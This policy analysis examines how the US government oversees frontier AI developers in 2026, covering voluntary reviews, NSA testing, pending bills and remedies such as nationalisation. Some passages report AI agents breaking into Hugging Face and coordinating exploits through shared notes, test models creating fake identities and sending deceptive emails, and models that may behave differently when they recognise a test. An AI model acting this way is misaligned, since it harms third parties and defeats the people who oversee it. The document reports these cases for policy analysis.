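The government's civilian testers work under separate agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST, which includes CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests. Under the order, the agencies in charge only have to consult NIST.

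The same analysis, written for Congress, lists ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model. A developer might decline to take part, the classified threshold might be too narrow, or a month might be too short. The order also relies on existing budgets, so the agencies must find the money and experts themselves.

### Whether a voluntary review works like a licence

A licensing law makes it illegal to sell or publish something without permission. No federal law does this for AI models, but critics with very different politics think the administration has achieved the same result without one. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who may have early access and when everyone else may use it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute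 used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" when he spoke to Semafor.

Their main evidence, apart from the June export order, is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. Sam Altman reportedly told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). In public he called the limited launch "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

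The administration can answer that OpenAI agreed to the wait, which lasted only 12 days from the preview to the go-ahead. Congress might have taken years to pass a law. A voluntary scheme is also easier to change when officials discover that a test does not work.

Speed is an advantage, but the critics are closer to the truth about whether companies have a choice, since OpenAI agreed just two weeks after the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's models.

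In some ways a licence would protect companies better. A licensing law normally sets out the conditions for approval, requires the regulator to explain a refusal and lets the applicant appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, even though the government had reportedly approved Fable 5's release.

No company is known to have refused a review under the August framework, so the penalty for refusing is not publicly known. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a model and denying it to the other's. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the public would have trouble finding out if it did, because the government does not publish its list of partners or its reasons for choosing them. The group accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic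 may have been legitimate, but it objects that Congress has not set any limits on that power.

### Whether dependence makes a government gentle

If dependence gives a supplier power, as Emerson argued, we would expect a government to be gentle with the AI companies it needs. The companies can also argue that strict rules would harm national security. Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. One of his examples is OpenAI's 2025 advice to the White House, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

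Abiri replies that this sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true:

- a country that moves faster by dropping its rules gains a lasting lead;
- the rules would have slowed innovation a great deal;
- moving faster without safeguards makes the country safer.

He disputes all three. On the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If every country reasons this way, each gives up its safeguards and none gets a lasting lead, which is the outcome his title describes. In security work, the best open-weight models still trail by several months, which is a longer lead than his figures suggest but not a lasting one.

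Some of the record fits the idea that governments regulate firms more softly when they depend on them. The White House cut the review period in the June order to a third of the length proposed in the draft. On 29 September, six companies signed a safety accord with Trump, who called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

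However, the administration opposed AI regulation before it depended heavily on these companies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says that Trump got rid of his predecessor's AI policies "immediately upon returning to office". That was more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so dependence may have reinforced the policy but cannot have caused it.

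In other cases, however, the US government has intervened. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's newest models, and officials got at least two companies to pause their cryptography research. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

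In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued the company on 16 November. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports. The lawsuit and a set of subpoenas show that officials were willing to confront the most important suppliers, though they do not prove wrongdoing.

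Neither the FTC nor California relies on these companies to find software flaws for it, so neither had much to lose. But the Pentagon did rely on Anthropic and treated it more harshly than the FTC did, which counts against the idea that dependence makes a government lenient.

Dependence seems to have affected the kind of control the government chose more than how strict it was. The national security agencies have set strict limits on who may use a model, on what terms they may use it, and who may be told about its discoveries. They have set these limits through private letters, contract clauses and requests, which officials can drop as soon as they need the company again. The administration has been much less interested in permanent rules about how companies build and test their models. One administration is too small a sample to show that dependence caused this pattern. Still, a law that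 applied equally to every supplier would be harder to set aside for a favoured one.

The companies' position has changed as well. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed the order, proposes that Congress make CAISI test the most capable models before their public release. This differs sharply from the call for deregulation that Abiri describes. But under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a model, and the company could release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

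### Whether need leads to more testing

A government that relies on a product may have more reason to test it, and as a customer it can demand access before it buys. The events of 2026 support this. In January 2025, Trump revoked an order directing the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' own safety tests, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Within two months of Mythos Preview's launch, he had ordered a new testing scheme, and by the end of August the NSA was asking for every model.

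The government came to need Mythos and to fear it at the same time, though, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Mythos could protect the government's networks, and according to Senator Warner it could also break into almost all of the classified ones. Either ability would have been a good reason to test it.

More testing also does not restore the oversight that governments have lost. A customer can use the test results to choose a product and keep them private. Legislators and the public learn about the risks only if someone publishes the results or gives outside inspectors the right to read them.

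### What a security agency may overlook

The NSA is a customer for models that are good at hacking, it helps to run the tests that measure this ability, and its director sets the threshold that brings a model under review. It therefore wants the high scores that it should worry about as a gatekeeper. The agency also benefits from early access, because it could use a new model for up to 30 days to look for flaws in foreign systems before the makers of the software had a chance to find and fix them. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models but does not specify them.

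The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It suggests that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure buildings and suitable staff.

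This would make the tests more independent of the companies but not of the Pentagon, which pays for much of the centres' work. One centre on the federation's list, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does mathematical research for the NSA. Published criteria for partners would be a clearer gain, because a hospital or a small utility could at least see why the government had turned it down.

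A larger worry is that the agency will test mainly for the danger it understands best. Two days before the June export order, Dario Amodei asked for mandatory outside testing of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up its own development. The order's classified tests cover only cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift from AI safety (whether a system behaves as people want) to protecting systems from attack.

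Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. Testing for this is different from testing hacking ability. If a model breaks into a test network once, the tester knows that it can. But a model that behaves well a hundred times may still behave badly later. Suppose it does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000 and the runs are independent. The chance that 100 test runs all look fine is

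0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

or 90 percent. The tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem even once. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

A review just before launch may come too late as well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used an unreleased OpenAI model. Nolan reports that, according to OpenAI's researchers, the trouble began in early May, when agents struggling with security tasks started leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. They later shared partial exploits and divided up the work. An inspector would have had to watch how the company used the model on its own computers, weeks before any launch, to catch this.

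The NSA also has less reason to look for unsafe behavior in models. It can run a model on closed networks, where an escape is less likely, and an agent that escapes onto the internet would mostly harm others. If the agency found that a model its analysts relied on sometimes ignored instructions, it would have to either give up a useful tool or accept the risk in secret.

Tests of hacking ability can unintentionally reveal loss of control. In July the AI Security Institute gave models internet access, switched off some of their safeguards and set them security tasks. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than separate failures, and the researchers did not fully understand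 what caused them. The public knows about the actions because the institute, a civilian body, chose to disclose them.

The September accord in Washington covers some dangers that the order's tests leave out. The six companies agreed to monitor their models' alignment (whether the models do what people intend) and to prevent the models from hacking into systems by themselves. They also promised external audits and oversight by a board committee. In October, a new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

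In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that these promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, and one of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated the Pentagon's contract terms with Anthropic. The conflict between buying models and judging their safety therefore exists on the task force too.

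The government itself therefore tests hacking ability, but lets companies choose the auditors who will check for loss of control. Its agencies may run other safety tests in secret, in which case outsiders can't judge whether those tests are any good.

### What the proposed remedies would restore

In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. By 4 December, three proposals more ambitious than these had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has passed, and any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

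| Remedy | What it could restore | Main cost or weakness | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian regulator | Public oversight | Needs scarce experts | In three federal proposals, none passed |
| Power to block a model, with court review | Leverage under known rules | Judges may defer to officials | Not law |
| State disclosure laws | Some public knowledge of risks | Reveal little about secret government use | California's in force, New York's due in January 2027 |
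| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation | Makes blocking a model hard | Company promised to revise it |
| Public testing capacity | Ability to judge suppliers | Money and guaranteed access | Depends largely on voluntary agreements |
| Several suppliers | Leverage | Duplicated work | Presidential policy |
| State-run models | Secrecy and leverage | Very expensive to keep up | Government copies of private models exist |
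| Nationalisation | Ownership, secrecy and leverage | May drive away staff and weaken outside checks | Discussed, not adopted |

### A civilian regulator

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her proposal, the FRONTIER Act, has changed a good deal. It grew out of a broader draft that, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June, would have overridden state laws for three years. The Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the first version of the act on 23 July. That version required audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

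Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, does not override stronger state laws. It lets the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. A company would therefore have no fixed standard to meet or to cite on appeal, which could leave a regulator with much of the discretion that critics dislike in the current scheme.

A civilian regulator could publish its reasons and answer questions from Congress in public, but it would still need people who can tell when a company or the NSA is wrong. If it depended on the NSA for its tests, it would be as weak as NIST was in 1989. The Commerce Department is also an imperfect place for such a regulator, since it issued the June order without publishing the evidence behind it.

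### Power to block a release

The three federal proposals differ in what a company must do before it releases a model. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval, which would make it a true licensing law. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also let the commerce secretary block an unacceptably dangerous release. It comes closest of the three to covering loss of control, because CAISI could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research.

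The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Victims could then go to court without first persuading a security agency that the harm mattered. Liability also would not depend on the judgment of evaluators, who may come to see things a company's way after years inside it, a familiar problem in bank supervision.

Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. At the AI Security Institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task a model could handle would grow by a factor of

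2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14

before the main rules applied. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could stop a model but would lack most of the tests that should inform the decision.

Anthropic's draft bill puts more of the burden on the government. The Next Web reported in October that Politico had published the confidential draft, which the company was circulating in Congress. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. After safety advocates criticised the bill, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

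Under that bill, the June order would probably have failed, because the public evidence showed a narrow jailbreak and no imminent catastrophe. Its failure would have spared many defenders a disruption. But the test might also stop the government from acting on a serious danger it could not yet prove, as is likely in the first days after a discovery.

A better rule would let officials stop a release immediately for a short time, then require them to justify it to a judge. Federal courts already issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, and these normally expire within 14 days unless the court extends them. The June order lasted 18 days, so under a similar limit the Commerce Department would have had to produce its evidence or let the models return. The Center for American Progress adds that the government should have to disclose any restriction and that Congress should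 perhaps be able to overturn it.

One weakness of court review is that judges would often have to rely on classified evidence from the agency whose decision they were reviewing. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the Pentagon suggests that some judges would give officials the benefit of the doubt. Review would still force officials to write down their reasons by a deadline.

Blocking a model also gives defenders only limited time. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that open models will soon have the same abilities, so governments should spend more on repairing software and less on restricting access. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget. The argument is persuasive about the long term. In the short term, a few months' delay is most useful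 if defenders use it to repair software, so the two policies work better together than alone.

### State disclosure laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who warn about serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI cites both, along with Illinois's SB 315, as evidence that the states agree on the basics.

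These state laws help address dangers that a security agency may overlook. A company has to report certain serious incidents to the state even if its largest federal customer would rather keep them quiet. State governments also depend less on frontier models for intelligence work than the federal government does. The laws help much less with questions such as what the NSA does with a model or why it asked a company to stop its research, because states cannot inspect a federal intelligence agency.

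OpenAI would like a single federal law to replace state rules on frontier safety. One set of rules would be cheaper to follow, and a company should not have to write three versions of the same report. But if Congress replaced the state laws and a later administration neglected the federal one, no state could require the reports. Congress could avoid this by letting companies file one report for every jurisdiction while states keep the power to enforce their own requirements.

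### Testing capacity and competing suppliers

Almost every remedy depends on public employees who can test a frontier model well. OpenAI's plan would make CAISI permanent, let it pay more competitive salaries and give it access to classified computers. These steps are sensible whatever one thinks of the rest of the plan. CAISI would also need a legal right of access to the models, because a company can otherwise withdraw from an agreement if the results are embarrassing.

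The testers would have to guard against accidents of their own, as the AI Security Institute's experience in July shows. They should also publish as much as they safely can. For example, they could report that a model had failed a test of human control but leave out how to repeat the failure.

Buying from several suppliers, as NSPM-11 encourages, would make it easier for an agency to stop using an unsafe model. It would not reveal to the public which uses the agency had agreed with each supplier. The agency would also still need to test the models, because they may share a fault if the companies train them in similar ways.

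### State-run models and nationalisation

A government can run a model without training it, as the Pentagon did with Claude Gov. This lets it keep its targets secret again at a modest cost, but it still depends on the developer. To end that dependence, it would have to train a rival model and pay to do so again with every generation. OpenAI suggests a middle course, a public reserve of computing power that would let the United States "evaluate, govern, and deploy" frontier models when national security required it.

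Nationalisation would go furthest, because the state would take over a developer or its models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would end up running the most advanced AI development. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The plan relied on contracts with private companies, so it would have increased the government's spending without ending its dependence on them.

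A president probably could not seize an AI developer without a law authorizing it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and a leading AI company would cost an enormous sum. The company might then be worth less than the government paid, since researchers could resign and foreign customers could leave.

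Hart and colleagues' reasoning implies that nationalisation would end the danger of a hold-up but weaken the incentive to improve the model. If the government merged the developers, it would also lose the benefit of competition between them.

Public ownership would not bring oversight by itself, as SHAMROCK and Crypto AG showed. A state-owned developer would need outside testing, incident reports and court review at least as much as a private one because, unlike Anthropic, it could not challenge a government order in court.
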